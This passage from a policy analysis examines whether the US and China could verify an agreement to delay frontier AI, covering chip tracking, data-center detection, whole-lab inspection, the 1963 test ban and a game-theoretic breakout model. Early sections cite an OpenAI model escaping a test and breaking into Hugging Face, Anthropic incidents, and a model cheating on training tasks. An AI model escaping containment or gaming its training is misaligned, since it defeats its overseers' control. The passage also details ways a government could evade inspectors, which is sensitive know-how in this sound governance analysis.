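News of the incidents spread quickly. By July 31, Thailand's cybersecurity agency had passed on the details in ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). The Chinese technology site DoNews covered Anthropic's acceleration threshold the day after the November 2 filing, in 杨 (2026), *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*. Chinese officials who follow AI almost certainly knew about both the incidents and the threshold.

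But there is no public sign that any Chinese rule cites the incidents or that Chinese officials have used them to argue for slower research. The CCTV post on a "genuine security threat" appeared more than a month after OpenAI's disclosure, but its main example was Claude's alleged monitoring of users. Beijing may see the break-ins as American carelessness, which would fit the demand in the post that Washington investigate its own companies first. The incidents may have influenced Mao Ning's December comment about guarding against loss of control, but she was answering a question about a slowdown. Russian officials don't appear to have used the incidents to argue for a delay either.

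The American government has made it harder for China to take its evidence seriously. In September, as the two governments were preparing to talk, American officials published a warning about Chinese companies copying American models. The Center for American Progress had proposed that American officials give a briefing on the Hugging Face incident, but neither government has announced one. Neither government can be sure that the other sees a shared danger in the news they can both read.

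### How the evidence scores

The table shows how each finding scores on the five tests for evidence that could lead to a joint delay. The scores are judgments. The two findings that suggest less danger give governments nothing to stop.

| Evidence | Harm to both countries? | Can a rival check it? | Does each know the other has seen it? | Does it show what to stop? | Does it come in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
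| Hugging Face break-in | Yes, if it could happen to either | Partly, from the victim's records | Probably, but not what the other concluded | Unsafe tests, more than frontier research | Yes |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Yes, on a small scale | Hardly | Probably | Badly isolated tests | Yes |
| Anthropic's cheating experiment | Yes, if other models behave the same way | Yes, by repeating it | Perhaps | Faulty training tasks | Yes |
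| METR's estimate | Only if faster research leads to loss of control | No, not the main evidence | Probably | Yes, automated AI research | Perhaps barely |
| Anthropic's threshold statement | The same | No | Probably | Yes, automated AI research | Perhaps barely |
| Staff warnings | Yes, if they are right | No | Probably | They disagree | Yes |
| Google DeepMind's report | It found no speed-up | No | Probably | No | May already be out of date |
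| Biology trial | It found no significant help | Yes, by repeating it | Perhaps | No | Tested older models |

The Hugging Face break-in is the strongest evidence overall, but it supports safer testing more than a pause. METR's estimate is better evidence for slowing research, but the Chinese government couldn't verify most of it independently.

### What secrecy costs abroad

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible reason, similar to the one for withholding the bird flu methods.

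METR could at least disclose when its findings depended on hidden evidence. But it also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a Chinese scientist who can't see the evidence can't judge whether METR chose the right ones.

Beijing also has reasons to think that Anthropic might exaggerate or understate its progress. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous. When Anthropic suggested in June that the world might benefit from a slowdown, it had just filed to sell shares to the public and was worth $965 billion.

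Yet two months later, Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. The public version of its August risk report said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the figure just below two and said a higher one was plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

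Chinese officials will ignore the warnings if they think American companies exaggerate, and will try to catch up faster if they think the companies hide their real progress. Neither belief would make them more willing to agree to a delay.

The outside review of the Hugging Face incident was also limited, because OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. Their 91-page analysis covers the break-in, but not the warnings that OpenAI missed in May and June or the intrusion into its own network on July 19. Other governments have to rely on OpenAI for information about those. Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript and held back the rest, at least for now, to protect the organizations its models had attacked.

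The American government was still keeping its AI testing framework secret in early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). China therefore can't tell which abilities worry American officials enough to hold a model back. The two governments would have to agree on those abilities before they could define a shared threat.

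Tests on public models avoid some of these problems. On November 20 METR published its own results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Scientists in China or Russia could run similar tests on any model they could access, without trusting Anthropic's data. But Kinniment and colleagues find that these abilities are getting harder to measure, and the models that most worry the companies' own staff are not public.

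## How compliance could be checked

To check an AI delay, inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips exist, where they are, what they are computing and what researchers are working on. Inspectors could start counting and locating chips within months if governments let them in. To work out what a chip is computing, they will need equipment that nobody has finished building. Research is the hardest to check because a new idea may need only a few people and a few chips. A limit on very large training runs would therefore be much easier to verify than a ban on research.

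Scher and Thiergart assume any cheating would be done by a powerful government willing to spend billions to avoid getting caught. They want checks strict enough to make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. They think governments could verify many kinds of agreement at short notice, but only by giving inspectors extensive access, because most of the technical methods still need years of research.

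In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six layers of checking: security features inside chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. They think each layer could eventually verify an agreement by itself. The layers that rely on people could start soon, though nobody knows how well they would work. A determined government could probably get around the others until engineers improve them.

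### How many chips exist

Production records are the best place to start because, by Scher and Thiergart's count, fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips. Inspectors could record each new chip's serial number at the factory and track the chip through testing and packaging to a data center. They would also need access to the Chinese factories that supply Huawei, and Beijing has so far had no reason to open them.

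*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this is enough to control new chips, since governments could halt production if tracking failed. It also argues that a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. Some of the paperwork already exists. In January 2026, the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to check who their customers are and to have an outside laboratory confirm their chips' performance, as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China (Astral Codex Ten, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*).

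Chips that have already been sold are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide, of which Epoch has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest are in China, and the others belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that with more work, investigators would trace all but about a million.

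Suppose inspectors tracked 98.5 percent of 20 million chips, leaving 300,000 unaccounted for. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) treats 100,000 H100s, or an equivalent number of other chips, as enough for a frontier training run. If one government had all the missing chips, it could carry out three such runs at once.

Astral Codex Ten says that under Plan A, the United States could be confident of tracking at least 98.5 percent of China's chips. If China has about a tenth of the world's chips, or two million, at most 30,000 would be missing. Applying the 98.5 percent to all the world's chips would overstate the number missing under the plan.

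| Missing chips | Time to train a model at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations | Time to train a model the size of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | About a day | 13 to 19 months |
| 300,000 | 2 to 3 hours | 6 to 8 weeks |

These times treat every chip as an H100 and assume that real training runs take two or three times as long as the theoretical minimum. They also assume that all the missing chips can work together, which favors the cheat, since smugglers and small companies probably hold many of them separately. But the world will have many more chips by 2029, when Plan A's deal begins, so the same 1.5 percent would amount to more chips.

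Even a very good count would not be enough to enforce MIRI's limit, because a country with 30,000 hidden chips could break it overnight. It would be quite useful for enforcing a limit near the size of Grok 4, since the country would have to keep those chips hidden for more than a year to break that limit.

### Where the chips are

Each country would begin by declaring its data centers and listing the chips in them. Inspectors would then visit and check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up this registry and these visits in less than a year. To keep chips from leaving between visits, inspectors could install cameras and watch the gates. Under the START treaty of 1991, American inspectors similarly watched the gates of a Russian missile factory around the clock.

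Chips could eventually report their locations. A server would send a chip a signal and time the reply, and because no signal travels faster than light, a quick enough reply would prove that the chip was nearby. Scher and Thiergart expect this to take two to four years. But each chip would sign its replies with a secret key. A superpower could perhaps extract the key from today's chips and use it to make a chip in a hidden data center appear to be in a declared one.

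Finding data centers that nobody declared is much harder, and it depends mainly on their size:

| Chips, counted as H100s | Power | What a satellite would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment on a building that is oddly small for it |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

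Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. Still, MIRI's draft would require countries to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, about 600 times smaller than what satellites can reliably find.

Electricity records would help a little. Data centers, unlike offices, use about the same amount of power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites, some of which use as much as 500 megawatts. Inspectors could visit a few hundred suspicious sites, but not the millions of buildings that use as much power as 100 chips.

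A government might also hide a large data center underwater. Microsoft ran a small one on the seabed off Scotland from 2018 to 2020, and a Chinese company now operates others commercially. Teague and colleagues asked whether a country could hide 100,000 H100 chips this way. Cooling would be easy, and satellites probably wouldn't detect the warmer water. But when Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, training was unexpectedly interrupted about every three hours. Repairs often require a person to unplug a part or clean a cable, which is very hard inside a sealed underwater capsule.

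The builders would also need one of the 60 or so ships that can lay seabed cables, and other countries can track those. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheat would do better to put the chips underground or in an ordinary-looking factory, where deliveries and repair workers would attract little attention. Koopmanschap and Barten say inspectors couldn't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

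The largest AI projects are getting harder to hide because they need so much electricity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the leading machine of March 2025 needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households, and that if trends continue, the leading machine of June 2030 will need 9,000 megawatts. A country could hardly build the world's best model in secret. But as training methods improve, smaller facilities, which are easier to hide, will be able to train models as capable as today's best.

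### What the chips compute

Once inspectors know where a data center is, they have to find out what it is doing. The operator could declare every job it ran, and inspectors would check that the jobs were real and took up nearly all of the chips' time.

Suppose a data center has 10,000 H100s, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the inspectors' measurements could be off by 5 percent, they couldn't tell whether 360,000 of those hours went to something undeclared. At realistic speeds, those hours would provide about half the computing needed to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations, so an operator could train a forbidden model in about two months while staying within the margin of error. Training a model as big as Grok 4 this way would take decades.

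Inspectors could check that a declared job was real by running part of it again and comparing the results. If an operator had faked 1 percent of its records to hide forbidden work, inspectors who repeated 300 randomly chosen pieces would find at least one fake about 95 percent of the time, assuming a fake always fails the test. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to invent results that pass without running the job, and that researchers still need better tests for this.

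The inspectors would also need a place where they could repeat the work but not steal it. Baker and colleagues suggest a room inside a room. The inspecting country would supply and guard the computers in the inner room, so it could trust the results. The inspected country would guard the outer room and let only a small amount of information out, such as whether the work passed the check. Nobody has yet built such a place to the standard two rival governments would require.

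The other methods vary in how much they would reveal and how soon they could be ready:

| Method | How it would work | Readiness | How a cheat might defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on connections | Split chips into small groups that can exchange only a little data with other groups | Small changes to existing equipment | Find training methods that need less communication |
| Network taps | Copy or fingerprint the data that chips exchange, to compare with declared jobs | Design stage | Disguise the data |
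| Power and heat sensors | Compare a chip's power use with what its declared job should need | Research problems unsolved | Hide small jobs within the measurement error |
| Locked box around the chip | A second processor checks the chip, and tampering destroys it | One to two years to develop, then about a year to install | Plant a flaw in the box before installation |
| Features inside the chip | The chip keeps a signed record of its own work | At least two years, probably longer | Extract the keys or tamper with the design |

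Limiting the connections between chips may be the most useful method in the near term. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust its weights, whereas a chip that answers a user's question sends out only a little text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of about 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. Inspectors could confirm the wiring with visits and cameras, without seeing any code. The limit would inconvenience companies whose models produce images or video, which take much more data than text.

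*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes using network taps to record a timestamped fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a data center. An operator who was later asked about a job would have to produce data that matched the fingerprint, and so couldn't substitute altered data. A MIRI design, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, would also use taps and then examine the evidence on computers with no outside connection. Neither method would cover data centers that inspectors didn't know about.

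Features inside chips could reveal the most, but they have a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security chip. Baker and colleagues also worry that the companies that design and make a chip could hide a weakness in it on their government's orders. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing just four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

Governments could avoid many of these problems by switching chips off. An inspector can easily confirm that a chip has no power, and even more easily that it has been destroyed. This would be a large sacrifice, because most AI chips do useful and harmless work. But two countries that wanted to delay AI quickly could shut down or scrap an equal share of their chips while they built better ways to monitor the rest.

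### What researchers are working on

A government that wanted to cheat would need people to carry out the research. Papers on major models list many contributors: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Inspectors could interview staff separately and look for contradictions. They could also offer rewards for reports of violations and meet staff regularly in person, so that someone who wanted to talk wouldn't have to make a suspicious phone call. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of what their company has declared, since they would be the first to notice a lie.

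All of this could begin soon, but it would work less well where people fear their own government more than they want the reward. A Chinese engineer who told an American inspector about a secret project might go to prison for espionage. A government could also staff the project with a few loyal people and watch them closely.

AI is making secret projects easier to hide. As AI systems take over more research, such projects will need fewer researchers who might talk. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could train their AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Whoever ran a secret project would presumably remove that training first, but the people who removed it could still talk.

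### Whole-lab inspection

Choussat and Khoja propose relying on people instead of waiting for new technology. Under their plan, called whole-lab inspection, American inspectors would work inside Chinese AI companies and Chinese inspectors inside American ones. They could read the companies' messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but couldn't change anything. They could also walk around offices and data centers and question employees.

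Much of the information needed to check compliance already exists. Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments. Inspectors could have AI systems search these records for signs of forbidden work, starting with the jobs that use the most computing power. They might find, for example, that a job described as a test of an existing model was in fact training a new one.

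Whole-lab inspection would let governments enforce rules that they couldn't enforce by counting chips. They could limit how long AI agents work without supervision, or forbid agents to start training runs. They could also allow further training only for approved purposes, such as medicine or making models harder to misuse. Because inspectors would see experiments as well as large training runs, it is the only method in this section that comes close to checking research directly.

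Skeptics say that no government would accept inspectors without technology to protect its secrets, and that this technology isn't ready. A state could extract a chip's keys, for instance, or use lasers to alter its calculations. Choussat and Khoja reply that human inspectors don't need the technology, and that rivals already steal many of these secrets. Their answer shows that inspection is technically possible today, but not that governments would accept so much spying.

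They also compare an unapproved training run to a plane trying to take off without air-traffic control noticing, which overstates how easily inspectors would detect one. OpenAI's own staff had all the access that inspectors would have, and nobody was deliberately hiding anything from them, yet they took a week to learn of the Hugging Face break-in. Inspectors who depended on the company's logs would do worse if the company falsified those logs with its government's help.

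METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are a more encouraging precedent, because that was long enough for a small outside team to estimate the company's progress. But Anthropic had invited METR and wanted the work to succeed, so the visit does not show that outsiders could catch a company that lies.

Some violations would also be a matter of opinion. Choussat and Khoja would permit training that helps models write code with a mathematical proof that it works. This training would probably also make models better at programming in general, which is a large part of AI research. An American inspector and a Chinese company might disagree in good faith about whether it was a violation or safety work.

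Finding enough inspectors would also be difficult. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says site inspections are usable today but take a lot of labor and can't monitor a site continuously. Having inspectors work inside a company every day would solve the continuity problem but take even more labor. China has dozens of strong AI companies, and each would need inspectors who knew Chinese and understood frontier research.

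Choussat and Khoja point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. This is good evidence that rivals can admit inspectors to very secret places, but weaker evidence that inspectors would succeed at AI companies, because ideas are much harder to keep track of than warheads.

### How well the checks work together

Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. Suppose that four checks each catch a cheat 30 percent of the time, and that they are independent, so one failing doesn't change the chance that the others will. Each misses 70 percent of the time, so the chance that all four miss is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent, and the chance that at least one catches the cheat is about 76 percent.

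In practice, different checks often fail for the same reason. If the forbidden work happens in a secret data center, taps, sensors, connection limits and repeated jobs at declared sites will all miss it. If only a few loyal people know about the work, whistleblower programs and interviews will both fail.

Suppose there is an even chance that the cheat uses a secret site, where none of the four checks works. At a declared site, each check catches it 60 percent of the time. Each check still catches 30 percent of cheating on average, as before, but together they now catch only about 49 percent. A clever cheat would always use the secret site, and these four checks would never catch it.

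Baker and colleagues say that a verification system is only as good as its weakest part. They divide the work into confirming that declared jobs happened, that those jobs obeyed the rules, that known data centers did nothing else, and that there are no secret data centers. Extra effort on the first three does little good if secret data centers are easy to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten looked at eight sets of proposals and found that most of the attention had gone to monitoring known sites rather than finding hidden ones.

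The checks can also strengthen one another. A government that tampered with its chips would need engineers to design the flaw and technicians to install it, any of whom might reveal it. A secret data center would need electricity, repairs and chips that a count could show were missing. Combining chip counts, site visits and interviews would therefore be better than putting four different monitoring devices in the same building.

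Adding more checks also raises the chance of a false alarm. If four independent checks each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging an honest country, the chance that at least one of them will do so is about 19 percent. The governments would need a way to settle doubtful cases, such as a quick extra visit, or they would soon stop believing the alarms.

### What inspectors would probably miss

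Research ideas are the hardest thing for inspectors to detect. A small team could test a better training method on a few dozen chips and record it in a small file, so inspectors would struggle to prove that nobody was breaking the research ban that Scher and colleagues propose. The team might also stay within the limit on training by improving the method for years and using it only after its country left the agreement.

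Plan A's rule that companies publish their research has the same weakness. Inspectors can confirm that a company published something, but they would find it harder to tell whether it withheld its best idea. Inspectors who could see the company's experiments might still notice that its models were improving faster than its published methods could explain.

A cheater could also spread a training run over many small sites. Ten sites with 9,000 chips each would be too small individually for satellites to detect reliably, but together they would have nearly enough chips for a frontier run. However, slow connections between the sites would leave the chips idle much of the time. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful run of this kind has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale.

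That makes scattered training a small threat to a limit near the frontier, but already a serious one to a very low limit. A thousandth of Grok 4's training would be about 5 × 10²³ operations, half of MIRI's maximum and 50 times the amount that a developer would have to report. Phones and home computers are less of a worry. Plan A estimates that a cheater would need 5 to 10 percent of the world's supply to train one frontier model, which nobody could arrange in secret.

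The third way to cheat is to hide forbidden work inside permitted work. Scher and Thiergart point out that an operator could make training look like ordinary use of a finished model by running the training 20 percent more slowly. Inspectors might catch this by recording how much power the permitted job uses and then watching for changes.

It would be harder to catch an operator that really was running a permitted model. Suppose a company has 50,000 monitored chips that may be used to answer questions but not to train models. It gives a permitted model millions of programming problems and saves the best answers. Then it trains a new model on those answers, using a few hundred chips in a warehouse. The monitored chips do nothing forbidden, and the warehouse is too small to spot by satellite. To find the cheating, inspectors would have to ask why the company wanted so many answers and where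 it sent them.

A company could use its permitted model to design a better training method. Inspectors couldn't distinguish this from ordinary programming work by measuring power use. They would have to read the model's prompts and replies, which is possible under whole-lab inspection but not with the less intrusive methods.

### The 1963 test ban

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with nuclear tests, and they partly solved it by banning only the tests they could detect. The pressure for a ban came largely from fallout. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll dropped radioactive ash on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September. By the early 1960s, scientists were finding radioactive strontium from nuclear tests in children's teeth.

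Drifting fallout also revealed any test in the atmosphere, but underground tests left much less evidence. In 1958 experts from both sides met in Geneva and proposed about 170 monitoring posts around the world. But new American measurements soon suggested that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Other scientists calculated that a country could muffle a bomb by setting it off in a large cave.

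The United States wanted to settle doubtful cases by sending inspectors to the places where the ground had shaken. The Soviet Union suspected that the inspectors would spy. The two governments argued for years about the number of visits. At one point the United States wanted about 20 a year and the Soviet Union offered three. By early 1963 the United States had come down to seven, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept only two or three. He complained that the Americans had led him to think this would be enough.

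The difference between three visits a year and seven probably mattered less than either side believed. Suppose there were 70 suspicious tremors a year and one of them was a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 10 percent chance of finding it with seven visits and about a 4 percent chance with three. Better instruments could have reduced the number of suspicious tremors, which would have helped much more than four extra visits. Negotiators on AI could also waste years arguing over how many data centers to visit before anyone knows how to find the hidden ones.

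In the summer of 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union gave up on a complete ban on nuclear tests. On August 5 they and Britain signed a treaty that prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris left the country, and it required no inspections. Each side relied on its own aircraft, satellites and instruments to detect violations by the other.

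The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France and China refused to sign and went on to test in the atmosphere. It did not stop the arms race. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground.

Governments could similarly set the limit in an AI agreement according to what inspectors can detect. If inspectors might miss 30,000 chips, a cheat would need to run all of them for about a year to exceed a limit of 3 to 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That limit is roughly the amount of computation used to train Grok 4, and hundreds of times MIRI's maximum. The two countries could then lower it as inspectors found more of the missing chips. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, which would be a good start.

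The 1963 test ban treaty reduced fallout because it banned the tests that caused most of it. An AI agreement that covered only large training runs would leave companies free to look for better methods, run their existing models for longer and use AI to do more of their research. If the danger grows mainly through those activities, an enforceable limit on training runs would reduce it much less than the test ban reduced fallout. Whole-lab inspection could cover some of these activities at known companies, but a small secret laboratory could continue all three.

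## How long cheating could still be answered

Detecting cheating helps only if there is still time to respond. During a pause on frontier AI, that time would probably shrink every month even if both countries kept their promises, because their computing power would keep growing while their models stayed the same. In the main example from Li Gan's model, two rivals could sustain a pause for about 19 months, and only if they could respond to cheating immediately.

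Suppose the United States and China stop frontier development on January 1, 2028, with the United States six months ahead. If China secretly resumes on January 1, 2029 (a breakout), by Gan's figures it would catch up with the paused American models around September 19. The United States would therefore have a response window of 8.6 months.

If inspectors discover China's project on June 1, Washington might need six weeks to confirm the finding and decide what to do, and American companies might need another month to restart. They would be training again by mid-August, still ahead of China. If inspectors discover the project on August 1, the companies would not be training again until mid-October, and China would already have passed them despite being caught.

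### Gan's model

Gan follows AI from the point where it can automate the engineering work of machine learning to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, F, runs from 0 to 1 between those points, and a leader at full speed gets there in 18 months. Its progress per month is

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

K is the country's computing power, which doubles every six months, and x is the share it spends on making models more capable. The rest goes to customers and safety research. Because of the square root, four times the computing power only doubles the speed. φ(F) measures how much the models help with research, and it rises tenfold from start to finish.

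The follower's capability, f, grows in two ways:

df/dt = a × e^(γt) × φ(f)/φ(0) + δ × (F − f)

Part of the follower's progress comes from its own research, which starts at speed a and grows with its computing power at rate γ. The rest comes from learning from the leader or copying it. Such learning and copying closes a fraction δ, or 10.6 percent, of the remaining gap each month, and at first supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. Once the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as the gap narrows, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. If its own research stayed at speed a, closing a gap G would take ln(1 + δG/a) ÷ δ months.

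During a pause that both sides honor, F and f stay fixed but computing power keeps growing. A breakout that starts later has more computing power from the first day, so it closes the same gap sooner. The American lead would look unchanged, but it would leave less and less time to respond to cheating.

The monthly risk of catastrophe is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having a model of a given capability, k is the danger of moving to a stronger one, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later capability level by almost two-thirds, so both sides gain something from a pause.

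Gan then asks whether each government would keep its promise. A country values survival at Y and control over AI at a further Z. If nobody wins outright, it expects a share χ of Z. Developing AI lowers its payoff by c, and pausing lowers it by d. The risk of catastrophe is p₀ if neither country races, p₁ if one does and p₂ if both do.

| Outcome for a country | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
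| Both pause | C = (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and gets no answer in time | B = (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c | 3.2 |
| Both race | R = (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival races | L = (1 − p₁)Y − d | 0.6 |

The example sets Y at 1, Z at 4, χ at one half, c at 0.8, d at 0.2 and the three risks at 10, 20 and 40 percent. These values make the game a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race if there are no inspections.

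With inspections, a cheat whom the other side discovers in time gets R instead of B. Let m be the average number of times per month that inspectors would discover a breakout, and w the response window in months. The chance of discovery within the window is 1 − e^(−mw), and cheating doesn't pay if

m ≥ ln[(B − R) ÷ (C − R)] ÷ w, or 0.383 ÷ w

Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing, so m can be at most about 0.056. Cooperation is possible only while both countries are willing to pay for enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable. In this example, that requires a window of at least 6.89 months in which cheating can still be answered.

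| Months into the pause | Time to catch up after a breakout | Monitoring needed (m) | Can cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | No |

The catch-up time drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but the countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

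The date moves a lot when Gan changes the inputs:

| Case | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and can verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A response takes one month to carry out | 14.8 |
| A response takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |

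Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, so each country has more to lose by ending it. Halving the cost of monitoring is enough for nearly all of the 36-month pause in the example, since a breakout after month 31.8 wouldn't catch up before the pause ended. Plan A's pause would last five years, far longer than in any of these cases.

Deterring a breakout also requires a lower chance of discovery than preventing one. At the start of the pause, a 32 percent chance of discovery in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To cut that to 10 percent, the countries would need about six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either would pay for.

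### What the dates depend on

Gan's dates are illustrations, not forecasts. No evidence supports the values for survival and control. The 18-month takeoff, six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that both sides believe the inspectors' findings. Even when cooperation can hold, the two sides may still race because each expects the other to cheat.

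The main example probably understates what China could do by itself. It assumes the follower's own research is only as strong as 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would allow, but Epoch AI's figures suggest China has about 14 percent of the United States' computing power. In Gan's table of closer rivals, the agreement could last until month 8.0 if the follower has 7 percent of the leader's computing power, but only until month 2.5 if it has 18 percent. If Chinese companies use their chips as well as American companies do, the limit for the United States and China would fall between those two dates.

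When the two sides are equally capable, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately. If any lead were decisive, the other side would have no time to respond, and no amount of monitoring would help. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would have to be before the other side couldn't recover. If a lead of six months of full-speed progress were enough, the agreement could never start. If it took 12 months of progress, cooperation could hold until month 12.4, and if it took the whole 18 months, until month 22.8.

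Even in the main example, it is uncertain how much a temporary lead matters. Gan treats the leader as having lost once the follower's models surpass the leader's paused ones. But if the leader waited out the full 36-month pause, it would still reach the finish first, in month 39.6. Being overtaken would be a disaster only if the follower could use its better models in the meantime, perhaps to disable the leader's laboratories. That is an extra assumption, though it seems possible if the models are good enough at cyberattacks.

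Gan also assumes that the cheating country can use all of its growing computing power. If inspectors were watching nearly all the chips, a secret project could use only hidden ones, and their number wouldn't necessarily double every six months. An agreement that stopped chip production could slow the project further. The full growth in computing power matters more if a government openly seizes its monitored data centers, but its rival would then know on the first day.

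### When the same work needs fewer chips

Better training methods also shorten the time available to respond to cheating. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given training job falls to a third each year. At that rate, a job that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 370 after three years.

More recent estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year and an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

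| Yearly fall in computing needed | Chips for the same job after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5,000 | 1,250 |
| Threefold | 3,333 | 370 |
| Tenfold | 1,000 | 10 |
| Fiftyfold | 200 | Less than one |

At the tenfold rate, the job would need no more than the 16 chips that MIRI's draft lets anyone own without declaring. The limit on training runs would also have to fall a hundredfold in two years to keep blocking the same models.

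Other sources fall across the range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold a year, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a halving every four and a half months, or about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher figure by tracking the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute. That is closer to what a cheat would be trying to do, which is to copy an ability that someone else had already shown to be possible.

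Epoch AI warns that all these numbers rest on few data points, and that much of the progress may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Progress through better data would partly help a cheater. In an early experiment, a small language model trained on a larger one's outputs kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the computing. A secret laboratory could do the same with any strong model the agreement allowed it to keep using.

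But a small laboratory might benefit less than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces 88 percent of the gains it could measure to two changes that help large training runs far more than small ones. In its experiments, switching to the transformer cut the computing needed about sixfold at one size and 26-fold at a size 30 times larger. The experiments were tiny by today's standards, so they are weak evidence about a secret project with hundreds of chips.

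Progress would also slow during a pause if companies stopped looking for better methods. Even if the computing power needed for a given result now falls tenfold a year, I think threefold is a reasonable guess for a pause with a fairly successful research ban. If the ban failed completely, a tenfold yearly fall combined with Gan's growth in chips would be equivalent to computing power doubling every two and a quarter months. Gan's date is already down to month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months.

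Another reason to respond before a secret training run ends is that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, as Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove that a government has deleted every copy. If the model could do AI research by itself, seizing the chips that trained it might be too late.

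### Ways to respond

A threat deters a breakout only if the other side believes it, and a useful response also has to work within the window.

| Response | How soon it would matter | Would a superpower believe the threat? | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume development | After a month or more | Yes, unless its rival fears a race more than defeat | Low at first |
| Sanctions | Months or years | Partly | Low |
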